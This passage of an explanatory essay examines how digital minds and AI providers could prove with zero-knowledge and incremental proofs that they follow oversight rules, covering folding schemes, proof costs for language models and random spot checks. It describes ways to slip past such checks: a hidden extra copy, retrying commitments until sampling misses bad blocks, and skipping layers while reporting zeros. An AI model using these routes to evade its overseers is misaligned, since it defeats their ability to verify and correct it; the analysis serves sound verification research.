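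A mind also takes in sights, sounds and messages that nobody can predict, so each step must accept new secret input. *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, by Afshar and Goyal, constructs incremental proofs for programs whose input arrives while they run. The proofs keep that input hidden, but they don't show that it was genuine. If a rule depends on a letter of consent, for example, the prover could have invented the letter, so the sender would have to sign it, as the expert signs judgments in the method of Chiesa and colleagues.

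### Rules with a memory

Once the person has deleted their earlier states, a rule about the whole history can depend only on information that each step passes to the next. For the resource rule, that information is a running total. Each step adds the units it used to train another mind, then shows with the binary-digit method that the new total is within the limit of 15.

| Step | Units spent | Running total | 15 minus total | Can the person prove the step? |
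|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 11, or 1011 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 11, or 1011 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6, or 0110 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 17 | −2 | No |

The overseer must also confirm that the total started at zero. If the person keeps it inside the commitment to their state, the overseer learns only that the total is within the limit.

Many other rules work the same way. The ban on running program 5 after program 3 needs a single 0 or 1. A deadline for answering messages needs a list of unanswered messages and their arrival times. The rule about analysing someone's private messages needs a list of analyses still awaiting consent, and that list must be empty when the month ends.

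However, the overseer has to decide in advance what information each proof carries forward. If it later adds a rule about past conduct, the latest proof won't show whether the person obeyed it, and they can't prove it from a trace they have deleted. They could keep an encrypted archive, but they would again have to store everything, and a thief who obtained the key could read their whole life.

### Minds that fork, merge and exchange messages

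Proof-carrying data extends IVC from a single chain of steps to a network of computers that send one another data. Its purpose is to ensure the integrity of distributed computations (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025). Every message comes with a proof that the message and everything it depended on followed the rules. The recipient checks this proof before using the message, then shows in its own next proof that the check succeeded.

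If a digital person copies themselves, both copies continue from the original's latest proof. If the copies later merge, the first proof afterwards shows that the merger was valid and that the merged person checked proofs of both histories. A conversation between two digital minds would work similarly, with each checking the other's proof before taking in its message. Biological humans have no proofs to check, so the system would have to accept their messages as ordinary input.

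Proof-carrying data can also make copies share one limit. If a person has used 4 of their 15 units when they make a copy, the forking step could give 6 of the remaining 11 to one copy and 5 to the other. A merger would add up whatever units they had left. This holds every declared copy to its share, but it can't prevent someone from starting a secret third copy from the same saved state and proof.

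### Folding two claims into one

In the original form of IVC, the prover makes a complete SNARK at every step and also proves that it checked the previous one. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla) avoids most of this work with a technique called folding. Folding combines two claims into one of the same size, which the prover can satisfy only if it could satisfy both originals, except with negligible probability. A digital person would fold each new step into a running claim and make a full SNARK only when the overseer asked for a proof.

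The method begins with a standard way of writing equations. Let z be the list of all the numbers involved in one step. Each equation multiplies one weighted sum of these numbers by another and requires the product to equal a third. The whole set of equations is

Az ∘ Bz = Cz,

where the tables A, B and C contain the weights and ∘ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The tables stay the same from step to step, and only z changes.

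Adding a random multiple of one solution of x · x = y to another generally doesn't give a new solution, because squaring a sum produces extra terms. For example, the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 9) both satisfy the equation. If the random number is r = 5, adding r times the second pair to the first gives x = 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 and y = 4 + 5 × 9 = 49, but 17² is 289.

Nova makes room for the extra terms by relaxing the equation to

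Az ∘ Bz = uCz + E,

where u is a number and E is a list of corrections. An ordinary step has u = 1 and E = 0. To fold two claims, the prover first computes the cross term

T = Az₁ ∘ Bz₂ + Az₂ ∘ Bz₁ − u₁Cz₂ − u₂Cz₁

and commits to it. Only then does the prover learn r, and the folded claim has

z = z₁ + rz₂, u = u₁ + ru₂, E = E₁ + rT + r²E₂.

In the example, T = 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 − 9 − 4 = −1. With r = 5, the folded values are x = 17, y = 49, u = 6 and E = −5. The relaxed equation holds, since 289 = 6 × 49 − 5.

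The next pair, (4, 16), folds in the same way. With r = 2, T = 17 × 4 + 4 × 17 − 6 × 16 − 49 = −9. The new values are x = 25, y = 81, u = 8 and E = −5 + 2 × (−9) = −23, and they fit because 25² = 625 = 8 × 81 − 23. The running claim now covers three pairs but still consists of four numbers.

Suppose a cheating prover uses the false pair (3, 10) instead of (3, 9) in the first fold. Multiplying out the relaxed equation shows that it holds only if

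r(T + r + 2) = 0.

For any T the prover committed to, only r = 0 and r = −T − 2 satisfy this. A real system picks r from a range so large that the prover has essentially no chance of getting either value.

The verifier never needs to see z, E or T, because Nova uses commitments that can be added together. Multiplying the commitment to z₂ by r and adding the commitment to z₁ gives a commitment to z₁ + rz₂. The verifier's part of folding is therefore a short calculation, which the next step can include in its own equations. Each step then runs the mind's program once and folds the claim about the previous step into the running claim.

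Folding adds about 10,000 equations to every step. That makes a step of a million equations 1% larger, but a step of 1,000 equations eleven times as large, so large steps are more efficient.

Kothapalli and colleagues measured about one second per step on a 16-core machine, with roughly a million equations in each step. Turning the running claim into a short zero-knowledge proof took about 25 seconds more, and the result was 8 to 9 kilobytes. They estimate that making a short proof every 24 steps at most doubles the total work, while making one every 240 steps adds about 20%. The uncompressed proof doesn't hide the steps' secret data, so a digital person would have to keep that proof private and send the overseer only the short ones.

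### Newer folding schemes

Nova applies the same equations at every step, but a mind may do many different things, such as forming a memory or running an outside program. Its successor SuperNova allows many types of step, and the prover does work only for the type it runs. HyperNova keeps this advantage and supports a richer form of equation. It can also fold several claims at once, which suits merging minds. ProtoStar, from the same period, allows equations with higher powers and can check with little computation that a value appears in a table. NeutronNova (2026) folds many claims at once, with a fixed overhead per step and work that grows only in proportion to the number of claims.

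These schemes rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Other schemes rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) presents a lattice-based scheme that works with small numbers, which ordinary processors handle quickly. Committing to a value takes less work when the value has fewer bits, which would help with a mind whose trace consists mostly of small rounded numbers. *Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) presents another lattice-based design, meant to be lighter than earlier ones.

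A third family of schemes needs only hash functions. In WARP, a scheme by Bünz and colleagues, the prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation, and the number of successive steps is unlimited. Nguyen and Setty object that hash-based schemes add many equations to each step. Elliptic-curve schemes are still the fastest, according to *Folding Meet Lattices*, though lattice-based schemes are catching up.

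Some newer schemes are less private than Nova. Dall'Ava (2026) warns in *LatticeBlindFold* that in nearly all of them, folding produces messages that leak information about the hidden data, and proposes a fix for SuperNeo. These leaks would matter most when one mind handed its running claim to another.

Nobody has yet built a complete chain of this kind for a digital mind, and work on large AI models is at an early stage. Solberg has built only part of what Sable would need to prove that it had checked its own earlier proofs. Checking one proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hashing operations. Proving those operations correct would take about 12 seconds at the speed of Solberg's prototype, not counting the rest of the check.

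### Do long chains stay secure?

The mathematical argument for soundness becomes weaker as a chain gets longer. To show that a prover can't cheat, cryptographers describe a procedure, called an extractor, that could recover a genuine history from anyone who can make a convincing proof. For Nova, the extractor works backwards one step at a time, and Lee and Seo explain in *On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System* that each step back at least doubles its running time. A mind that completed one step a second would reach 128 steps in just over two minutes. By then the extractor's running time would have grown by a factor of at least 2^128, about as much work as breaking the system by brute force, so the argument would no longer rule out a forgery.

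No known attack exploits the length of a Nova chain, but Lee and Seo show that the gap in the security argument could hide a real flaw. They designed a variant, Ephemeral-Nova, that meets the usual definition of security for short chains but allows forgeries in long ones. It relies on a number in which the effect of an early error can disappear. In a toy version, the number starts at 1, and each step squares it, multiplies the result by another number and takes the remainder after division by 5. The multiplier is 1 unless something has gone wrong. If the first multiplier is 2 and the others are 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 1, because 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 1. After three steps, the number is the same as if nothing had gone wrong. In the full version, the designer can delay this return to normal until after the steps that the security argument covers.

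Lee and Seo also give a new security argument that covers much longer Nova chains. It assumes that an attacker can make new points on the elliptic curve only by combining points they already have, and that the hash function has an extra security property. Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi (2025) observe in *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?* that most IVC schemes have security proofs only for a constant number of successive steps and rely on unproved assumptions beyond that. The hash-based scheme in *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* actually becomes open to attack once a chain exceeds a fixed depth.

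A digital person could reduce the problem by arranging the proofs in a shallow tree, because the argument weakens with how deeply the proofs are nested, not with how many steps they cover. If each proof covered a thousand others, a billion steps would need only three levels. A tree also lets many machines work on different stretches at once, which a mind would need if it thought faster than one machine could make proofs.

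Each fold also uses a hash function to compute r, following the Fiat-Shamir method, and the next step has to prove that the fold computed the hash correctly. The security arguments assume a perfectly random function, which nobody can write as a short set of equations, so designers have to trust a real hash function as a substitute. Chen (2025) describes this as both a security concern and a large computational burden, and proposes a folding scheme called Symphony that keeps hashes out of the equations.

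The most serious known failure of a system of this kind was in Nova's implementation, which alternated between two elliptic curves for speed, although the original paper described and analysed a version with only one. Nguyen, Boneh and Setty (2023), in *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves*, found that the two-curve version accepted false proofs. They took 116 milliseconds to forge a proof that they had run 2^75 rounds of a deliberately slow function, which would take more than a million years at a billion rounds a second.

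zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) traces the flaw to the way steps passed data to one another. Each step should attach a tag, a hash that fixes the state and running claim it hands on, so that nobody can change them on the way. The final check included an unnecessary extra claim and tested a tag from that claim instead of the one it should have tested. The repair removed the extra claim and made the check cover both necessary tags. Nguyen and colleagues proved the repaired version secure, and it also runs faster.

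An outsider can turn a valid Nova proof of one statement into a proof of a related statement without knowing the secret data behind it. Someone who obtained a digital person's proof could use it to make claims about them that they had never made. The overseer could guard against this by accepting only proofs that the person had signed.

### Recovering from a failed step

In an IVC chain, every new proof requires a valid proof of the previous step, so one failure prevents all later proofs, even if the person follows the rules from then on. The cause may be a breach of the rules, a damaged disk, or a software bug that leaves an honest prover without a proof.

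After a hardware failure, the person could go back to their last saved state and proof. They would lose every memory formed since then, though saving more often would reduce the loss. If they had also saved their inputs, they could run the same steps again, but they might consciously live through that time twice.

The overseer could keep a breach from ending the chain by having each step count breaches instead of forbidding them. Under the listed-program rule, the state would include a counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever program 3 or program 5 runs. A person who had run program 3 once could then prove that they had broken the rule exactly once. This would distinguish them from someone who had lost their records, but it would also require them to supply evidence against themselves.

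A software bug needs a different remedy, because the step may have followed the rules even though it has no proof. The overseer could sign the state after the failed step and accept it as a new starting point. The overseer would have to inspect what happened in that step first, since even one unproved step could put anything into the mind, including a weapon design finished on another computer.

Showing an inspector the complete states before and after the step would expose all of the person's memories. The person could avoid this by committing to their memory in small pieces, hashing each piece and then hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash remained. They could then reveal only the pieces that had changed and prove that the rest were unchanged. But a step that changed much of the mind would still expose much of it.

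## What does a full proof cost?

The overhead of a proof is the amount of computing needed to make it divided by the amount used by the computation being proved. The fastest full proofs for large language models have overheads of roughly 40 to 95. At an overhead of 80, a digital person with a fixed amount of computing power would use 80 units on proofs for every unit on thinking, and so would think at 1/81 of the speed they could reach without proofs. All the measurements so far are of language models and ordinary programs, so applying them to a digital mind requires several assumptions.

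### Where the work goes

Someone first has to translate the mind's program into equations. This happens only once, because the program stays the same as the mind learns, but the translation determines how much work every later step takes. An addition takes one equation, while comparing two 32-bit numbers by their binary digits takes more than 32. Newer systems replace many such equations with lookups, in which the prover shows that a value appears in a precomputed table. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) explains that the amount of work then depends on the size of the table and the number of lookups.

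Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices, and proving that this was done correctly takes relatively little computation. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B normally takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare Cr with A(Br), which takes only 3n². For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), both calculations give (63, 143). If someone changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. For n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proof systems use a more elaborate version of this check.

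The prover must also commit to the values that pass from one calculation to the next. Solberg's system, Sable, encodes these values in a list twice as long, so that one false value changes many entries, and then hashes the list. Because the trace doesn't fit in memory, Sable goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recomputes values instead of storing them.

Making the proof then requires a lot of arithmetic on random challenges. Sable uses a prime near 2^31 because numbers of that size suit the hardware. But a forger could too easily get lucky if there were only two billion possible challenges, so Sable draws them from a larger number system with at least 2^124 elements. Each element consists of several ordinary numbers, so multiplying two elements takes many ordinary multiplications.

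The predicate can account for almost none of the computation to be proved, or for most of it. A model with 32 billion parameters does about 32 billion multiplications per token. A linear probe that reads a state of 5,000 numbers adds 5,000 more, or about one for every six million the model does. But if the predicate relied on explanations written by a language model as large as the mind, at 300 tokens per state, it would take 300 times as much computation as the mind's own thinking.

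### Why floating-point numbers are hard to prove

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

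Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, may add the same numbers in different orders from run to run. Solberg notes that a model's results can also change with the number of requests it processes together, and that one changed token changes every later one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that language models' answers vary in practice even when the models are set to always choose the most likely token.

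A proof needs equations that hold exactly. It could reproduce every rounding step of the floating-point calculation, but Yoon and colleagues found that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first.

In arithmetic modulo a prime, large sums wrap around. For instance, 60 + 60 equals 19 modulo 101. A prover could exploit this to alter a computation while still satisfying the equations, so Sable also has to prove that values stay small enough not to wrap. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, Sable makes about 700 billion lookups, more than one for each value in the trace.

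The converted model also behaves differently from the original. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Conversion had little effect on the ability of two related models, which scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

A digital person might care much more about the difference. If they thought in floating-point numbers but proved a whole-number version, the proof would describe a slightly different mind, whose thoughts would soon diverge from theirs. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest AI provider with this mismatch sometimes can't produce a proof. The person could instead run on whole numbers. A mind built that way from the start would lose nothing, but converting an existing person would change them, and nobody knows how much.

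### Two measured systems

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve. Its test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that sends each token through only a small part of its network. Sable appeared the same month, and Solberg tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
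|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion, all active |
| Hardware for proving | One H100 GPU | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 | 41 to 50 |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
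| Zero knowledge | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines. Solberg compared Sable with his own software for running the whole-number model. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on eight H100s. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 across runs and 94 at the heaviest load.

Song adds that the FlashProve comparison uses vLLM's time for reading text, not writing it. Reading is faster per token because a GPU can process many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. A mind in which each thought depends on the last would run more like a model that is writing. It would take longer per token to run without a proof, so the overhead might be lower than 72.

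FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second is measured in tokens the model processes. By default, each proof covers a 1,024-token window but checks only one output token, the model's likeliest continuation of that window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model ranked it first. For a digital person, the amount of computation a proof covers matters more than the number of output tokens it checks, so 110 is still the figure to use. But proving each output token separately under the default setting would require about nine seconds of GPU time and an 18.78 MB proof per token.

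The proofs also arrive late. FlashProve reaches its full speed by handling 24 windows together, which takes about three minutes and 40 seconds.

FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights before it makes any proofs. One commitment can cover roughly 16 million requests, a limit that keeps the weights secret, so it adds negligible time per request. However, a digital mind's weights change as it learns. Repeating the commitment in full once a day would occupy one GPU for less than 3% of the day, but repeating it every minute would be impossible on that hardware. To commit that often, the mind would need a way to update the commitment only for the weights that had changed.

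Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents. A 16,384-token sequence takes 398 seconds to prove, and about half the work at that length goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The work for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so if a mind compared each moment with its whole past in this way, its computation would take steadily more work to prove.

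Secrecy seems to add little to the total time. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B, though only FlashProve hides its secret data. The comparison is rough because FlashProve's sequences are shorter and the hardware differs.

### General-purpose proving machines

A zkVM would be more convenient than either system, but it normally proves each processor instruction separately, so it can't use the shortcut for multiplying matrices unless its developers add it.

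The main test for zkVMs is Ethereum, a blockchain that processes transactions in batches called blocks. In late 2025 Succinct, the company behind SP1, announced that it could prove nearly all Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each with 16 GPUs. That is up to 192 seconds of GPU time for work that an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. Proving a block therefore probably takes hundreds of times as much computing time as processing it, or more, though GPU time and ordinary processor time aren't directly comparable. A digital person might use a zkVM for occasional outside programs and a specialised system for their own thinking.

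### From language models to minds

If the overhead is k, a person with a fixed computing budget runs at 1/(1 + k) of their unproved speed.

| Overhead | Speed | Calendar time for one day of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1.1% | 95 days |
| 80 | 1.2% | 81 days |
| 41 | 2.4% | 42 days |
| 10 | 9% | 11 days |
| 1 | 50% | 2 days |
| 0.1 | 91% | 26 hours |

The table is based on the assumptions that the mind computes much as a language model does, that it thinks and makes proofs on the same kind of hardware, and that evaluating the predicate takes little computation. If the predicate takes q times as much computation as the thinking, the total computation becomes (1 + q)(1 + k) times that of the thinking alone. At an overhead of k = 80, a predicate that takes as much computation as the thinking would halve the mind's speed from 1/81 to 1/162 of its speed without proofs.

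A brain emulation could have a much higher overhead. Each neuron connects to only thousands of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, so the emulation would have few large, dense matrices for the shortcut to work on. Each simulated neuron would also need its own calculations of voltage and timing, which are closer to the parts of a language model that take a lot of computation to prove.

Someone with more money could keep thinking at full speed and add hardware for the proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that can prove all of a model's layers in parallel once the model has run. In Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues' *DeepProve* (2026), spreading the work over several machines raised the proving speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Without that, the system proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, two small language models. Extra machines shorten the wait for a proof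 without reducing the total work.

A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so FlashProve's 110 tokens a second amount to about 3.7 trillion proved operations a second on one H100. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. At FlashProve's rate, proving that many operations a second would take about 270 H100s.

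At $2.50 per GPU-hour, which is roughly the rate Solberg's 6.4 cents implies, the costs would be:

| Operations a second | H100s to run the mind | H100s to prove it | Yearly cost of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.03 | 3 | $59,000 |
| 10^15 | 3 | 270 | $5.9 million |
| 10^17 | 330 | 27,000 | $590 million |

Carlsmith considered this whole range plausible. His estimates are for matching what a brain can do, and a faithful copy of a particular brain may take more computation. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating individual spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second, ten times the figure in the last row.

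Checking the proofs would take far less computation than producing them, but still a substantial amount. In the middle case, the GPUs would produce about 29 proofs a second. An overseer would need around 600 processor threads to check them as they arrived, and about 17 million gigabytes of storage a year to keep them all. Folding or IVC could replace them with one short proof, but this would make extra work for the person.

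### What would be tolerable, and who should pay?

Whether a person could tolerate an 80-fold overhead depends on how fast their mind would run without it. On hardware that could run them at 100 times human speed, they would still think slightly faster than a biological human. On hardware that could only just match human speed, an hour's conversation would take them more than three days.

Minds that made no proofs could do 81 times as much thinking for the same money, so even a fast mind that made them would be at a disadvantage. Employers would have a strong reason to hire minds that made no proofs, and digital people would have a strong reason to move to places that didn't require proofs. An overhead of 0.1 might be an ordinary cost of doing business, but the overhead of current full proofs is hundreds of times higher.

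If digital people had to pay for their own proofs, as drivers pay for vehicle inspections, they would have less money for the computation they need to be conscious. At an overhead of 80, proofs would take almost 99% of their budget, and someone who could barely afford to run full-time without proofs would spend most of the year switched off. A rule meant to restrict a few kinds of thought would in practice restrict all thought, especially for the poorest people.

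The case for making the overseer pay is stronger, because it would then have to decide whether the safety gained was worth the money. But anyone could increase its bill by thinking faster or making copies of themselves. The overseer could pay for proofs up to human speed for each person and charge for anything beyond that, though it would then need a fair way to count copies.

A prover needs the whole trace, which would reveal the contents of the person's mind. The overseer therefore couldn't save money by making the proofs itself, and renting machines from a company that specialises in proofs would expose the trace to that company. The proofs would have to run on 270 GPUs that the person trusts with a full record of their thoughts, which probably rules out the cheapest ones.

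### Which costs could still fall?

Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could prove an inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes, according to its developers' page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes that many in about nine seconds. Some of the improvement since zkLLM comes from newer GPUs, which also run the mind faster, so the overhead has fallen by less than the proving time.

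Better hardware could also speed up proving. Current AI chips are designed for low-precision floating-point arithmetic. Chips designed for arithmetic modulo a prime would speed up the proofs but not the mind's own computation. Larger batches help too: Sable proves four 4,096-token sequences together in 253 seconds, about a third less than it would take to prove them one at a time. A digital person could batch successive stretches of their own past if the overseer was willing to wait.

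Using less precise numbers is less promising. Yoon and colleagues found that reducing the number of bits, or the size of the lookup tables, often doesn't proportionally reduce the resources needed for the proof. It can also damage the model, especially when the internal states, rather than the weights, are made less precise.

Another fiftyfold reduction would cut the overhead from 80 to 1.6 and let a mind run at 38% of its speed without proofs. Getting the overhead close to zero would be harder with current methods, because a full proof has to commit to every value that passes between calculations, however little computation each commitment takes. Proving only a random sample of the trace would avoid most of that work but might miss a rare breach.

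## Can random checks replace full proofs?

Random checks can replace a full proof when breaking the rule would affect a large part of the trace, but they will usually miss a single brief violation. If proving work fell in proportion to the amount checked, proving 0.1% of a trace would cut an overhead of 80 times the original computation to 0.08 times, and a digital person would run at about 93% of full speed instead of 1.2%.

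### Commit first, choose later

A spot check covers randomly chosen parts of a committed trace instead of the whole. It works as follows:

1. The person divides the trace into blocks, adds a random number to each, and hashes them together in pairs until a single hash remains. They send that hash, the top of a "hash tree", to the overseer as the commitment.
2. Someone other than the person chooses block numbers at random.
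3. The person either opens those blocks, which means showing their contents, or proves in zero knowledge that they follow the program and obey the rule.
4. To show that a block belongs to the committed trace, the person supplies the hashes needed to recompute the path from that block to the top of the tree. In a tree with a billion blocks, this takes 30 hashes.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, built a system that uses random checks for language models. It splits a model's run into chunks, commits to the values that pass between neighbouring chunks, and proves a random selection of the chunks. It also always proves the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks (15%) took 277 seconds, which is 22% of the 1,256 seconds it took to prove them all. Some of the work doesn't shrink with the sample, because the prover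 always has to commit to the whole trace.

The choice of blocks must come after the commitment, or the person could cheat only in blocks that nobody will check. It must also come from a source outside the person's control. The Fiat-Shamir method derives the choice from the commitment itself, so the person could keep altering the commitment until the choice missed the bad blocks. Lim and Yong tried this attack on GPT-2, with 2 false blocks out of 25. Ten random checks would catch the cheating 65% of the time in a single draw, but a cheater who could retry needed only three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

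An overseer could prevent this by recording one commitment for each stretch of the trace before sending a random number. The person could still refuse to answer after seeing which blocks the number selected, so the overseer would have to treat a refusal as a failed check.

### What random checks can find

Suppose a share s of the blocks break the rule. One random check misses them with probability 1 − s, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching the violation is therefore

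1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 1% of a trace's blocks are bad, 299 random checks catch the violation 95% of the time. That rate depends only on the fraction of blocks that are bad, so 299 checks are as effective on a trillion blocks as on a million.

| Share of blocks that are bad | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
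| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

If only one of a trace's billion blocks is bad, a million random checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Even if the overseer never checked the same block twice, it would need to check 950 million blocks to have a 95% chance. Proving the whole trace would then take little extra work.

Sampling therefore suits rules that nobody can break in a small way, and the resource rule comes closest to being one. Suppose a day's trace has a million blocks, each of which can do at most one unit of computation, and the limit on training other minds is 100,000 units. Each block records how much it spent on training. The person proves in full that these records add up to no more than the limit, which takes only one addition per block, and random checks test whether the records are true. Someone who actually spent 110,000 units must have falsified at least 10,000 blocks,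 or 1% of the trace, so 299 checks would probably expose them. Someone who went over by 100 units might need to falsify only 100 blocks, and the same checks would then catch them only 3% of the time.

How well random checks work for the listed-program rule depends on how long the program runs, because a program that runs for hours leaves many bad blocks, while one that finishes in a millisecond may leave only one.

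Under the content rule, a mind that has 1,000 episodes of thought a day might have only one forbidden episode in a year. Checking 1,000 of that year's episodes at random would then have a 0.3% chance of finding it. A mind that spent a tenth of the year designing a weapon would be much easier to catch, provided the classifier recognised the individual episodes. But one false block would be enough to bring in a design finished on another computer.

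Sampling reduces false accusations. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking 1,000 episodes a year would give an innocent person about one false flag a year instead of one a day. But it also reduces detections of real violations by the same proportion.

### Spreading an error across the trace

A probabilistically checkable proof lets the overseer catch rare errors by sampling an encoded version of the trace instead of the trace itself. The person encodes the trace so that even one bad step affects most of the encoded version, and a few random checks will probably catch it. Theorists showed in the early 1990s that every statement in NP has a proof in this form, and that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits however long the proof is.

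The encoding uses polynomials, as in the full proofs described earlier. Take a trace of three numbers, modulo 11. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 has those numbers as its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, and the person writes down its values at seven more points:

```
x              1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10

trace 4,8,3    4   8   3   0  10   0   3   8   4   2
trace 4,8,5    4   8   5   6   0   9   0   6   5   8
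```

The traces differ in one entry out of three, but the encoded versions differ in eight out of ten. For the same reason, checking the equation that links U, V and Q at one random point exposes a single broken step. The overseer must also test that the committed numbers nearly fit a low-degree polynomial, because a cheat could otherwise commit to numbers that fit no such polynomial.

Many full proofs are thus spot checks on an encoded trace. Lim and Yong's system checks the raw trace instead, so it can detect a single bad chunk only by checking that chunk. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it proved 5 of 163 chunks, including 3 chosen at random from the 161 that don't touch the prompt or answer. If one of those 161 chunks were bad, there would be a 1.9% chance of selecting it.

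Encoding the trace lets random checks catch a single bad step, but it gives up most of the computation that sampling would save. Every encoded value can depend on every entry in the trace, so the person has to process the whole trace to produce the encoding, then commit to a list longer than the original. They also have to compute Q, which combines the equations for every step. These tasks are among the most computationally demanding parts of a full proof. Sampling the raw trace takes little computation because the person can leave most of it unproved, which is also why a rare violation can go undetected.

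### FlashProve-Next

Song designed FlashProve-Next to let an AI company prove that it ran the model it advertised. The proof covers the model's normal floating-point arithmetic instead of a whole-number version, and it accepts small rounding differences. It checks random samples from three pools of computation: reading the prompt, generating the reply, and choosing each output token.

Sampling the prompt and reply computations separately stops a provider from hiding cheating among honest work. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, a provider could generate the entire reply with a cheaper model while affecting only about 5% of the total computation. An overseer could similarly sample some kinds of a digital person's processing more heavily than others.

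FlashProve-Next can use the Fiat-Shamir method, so Song chose the number of samples to withstand a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts. If half of a pool is bad, each check halves the chance of escape, and 105 checks reduce it to 2^−105. Even 2^64 attempts then have a total chance of success of at most 2^−41. The three pools together need 315 samples. Protecting against smaller shares of bad computation requires more:

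| Share of a pool that is bad | Samples across three pools |
|---|---|
| 50% | 315 |
| 30% | 615 |
| 20% | 981 |
| 10% | 2,073 |

By the same formula, protection against 1% would take about 21,700 samples.

The default is 50%, so FlashProve-Next treats a response as acceptable even if just under half of the computation in a pool is bad. The checks would still catch nearly all violations close to that size, but they are much less likely to catch smaller ones. A provider with 1% bad computation in one pool would pass that pool's 105 checks about 35% of the time on the first attempt, and could retry if it failed.

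The share of blocks that fail a check can also be far smaller than the share of work skipped. In one of Song's tests, a cheat skipped every other layer of a model and reported zeros as the inputs to the missing calculations, which passed because zero times anything is zero. This saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as bad. Song's solution counts a calculation as bad if anything it recently depended on is bad, which raised the bad share in this test to 98.7%. An overseer who relies on the resource rule being hard to break in a small way would have to look for similar tricks.

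So far, these sampled proofs have taken much longer than running the model. For a model with about 600 million parameters, a proof with 315 samples took 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times the 3.84 seconds needed to run the model. A later version used 153 samples, a more powerful GPU and a faster proof method, and took its random challenge from outside. The proof took 450 seconds, or 570 including preparation, about 103 times as long as running the model. FlashProve's full proofs have a lower measured overhead, although the baselines differ.

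Longer traces should improve the ratio, because the number of samples stays the same. Song estimates that a proof for a context of 32,768 tokens would commit to between 5.2 and 6.6 billion values, while the 315-sample proof above committed to 5.25 billion for 152 tokens. For now, the total cost of proofs stays below the cost of running the model only if no more than about 1% of responses are proved.

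### A test that relies on statistics

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids almost all of the proving work. The prover runs a neural network and commits to the output of every neuron. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and checks its committed output by recalculating it from the network's committed weights and the outputs of the neurons that feed into it. The verifier then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

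For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a full proof on the same machine. The lightweight proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

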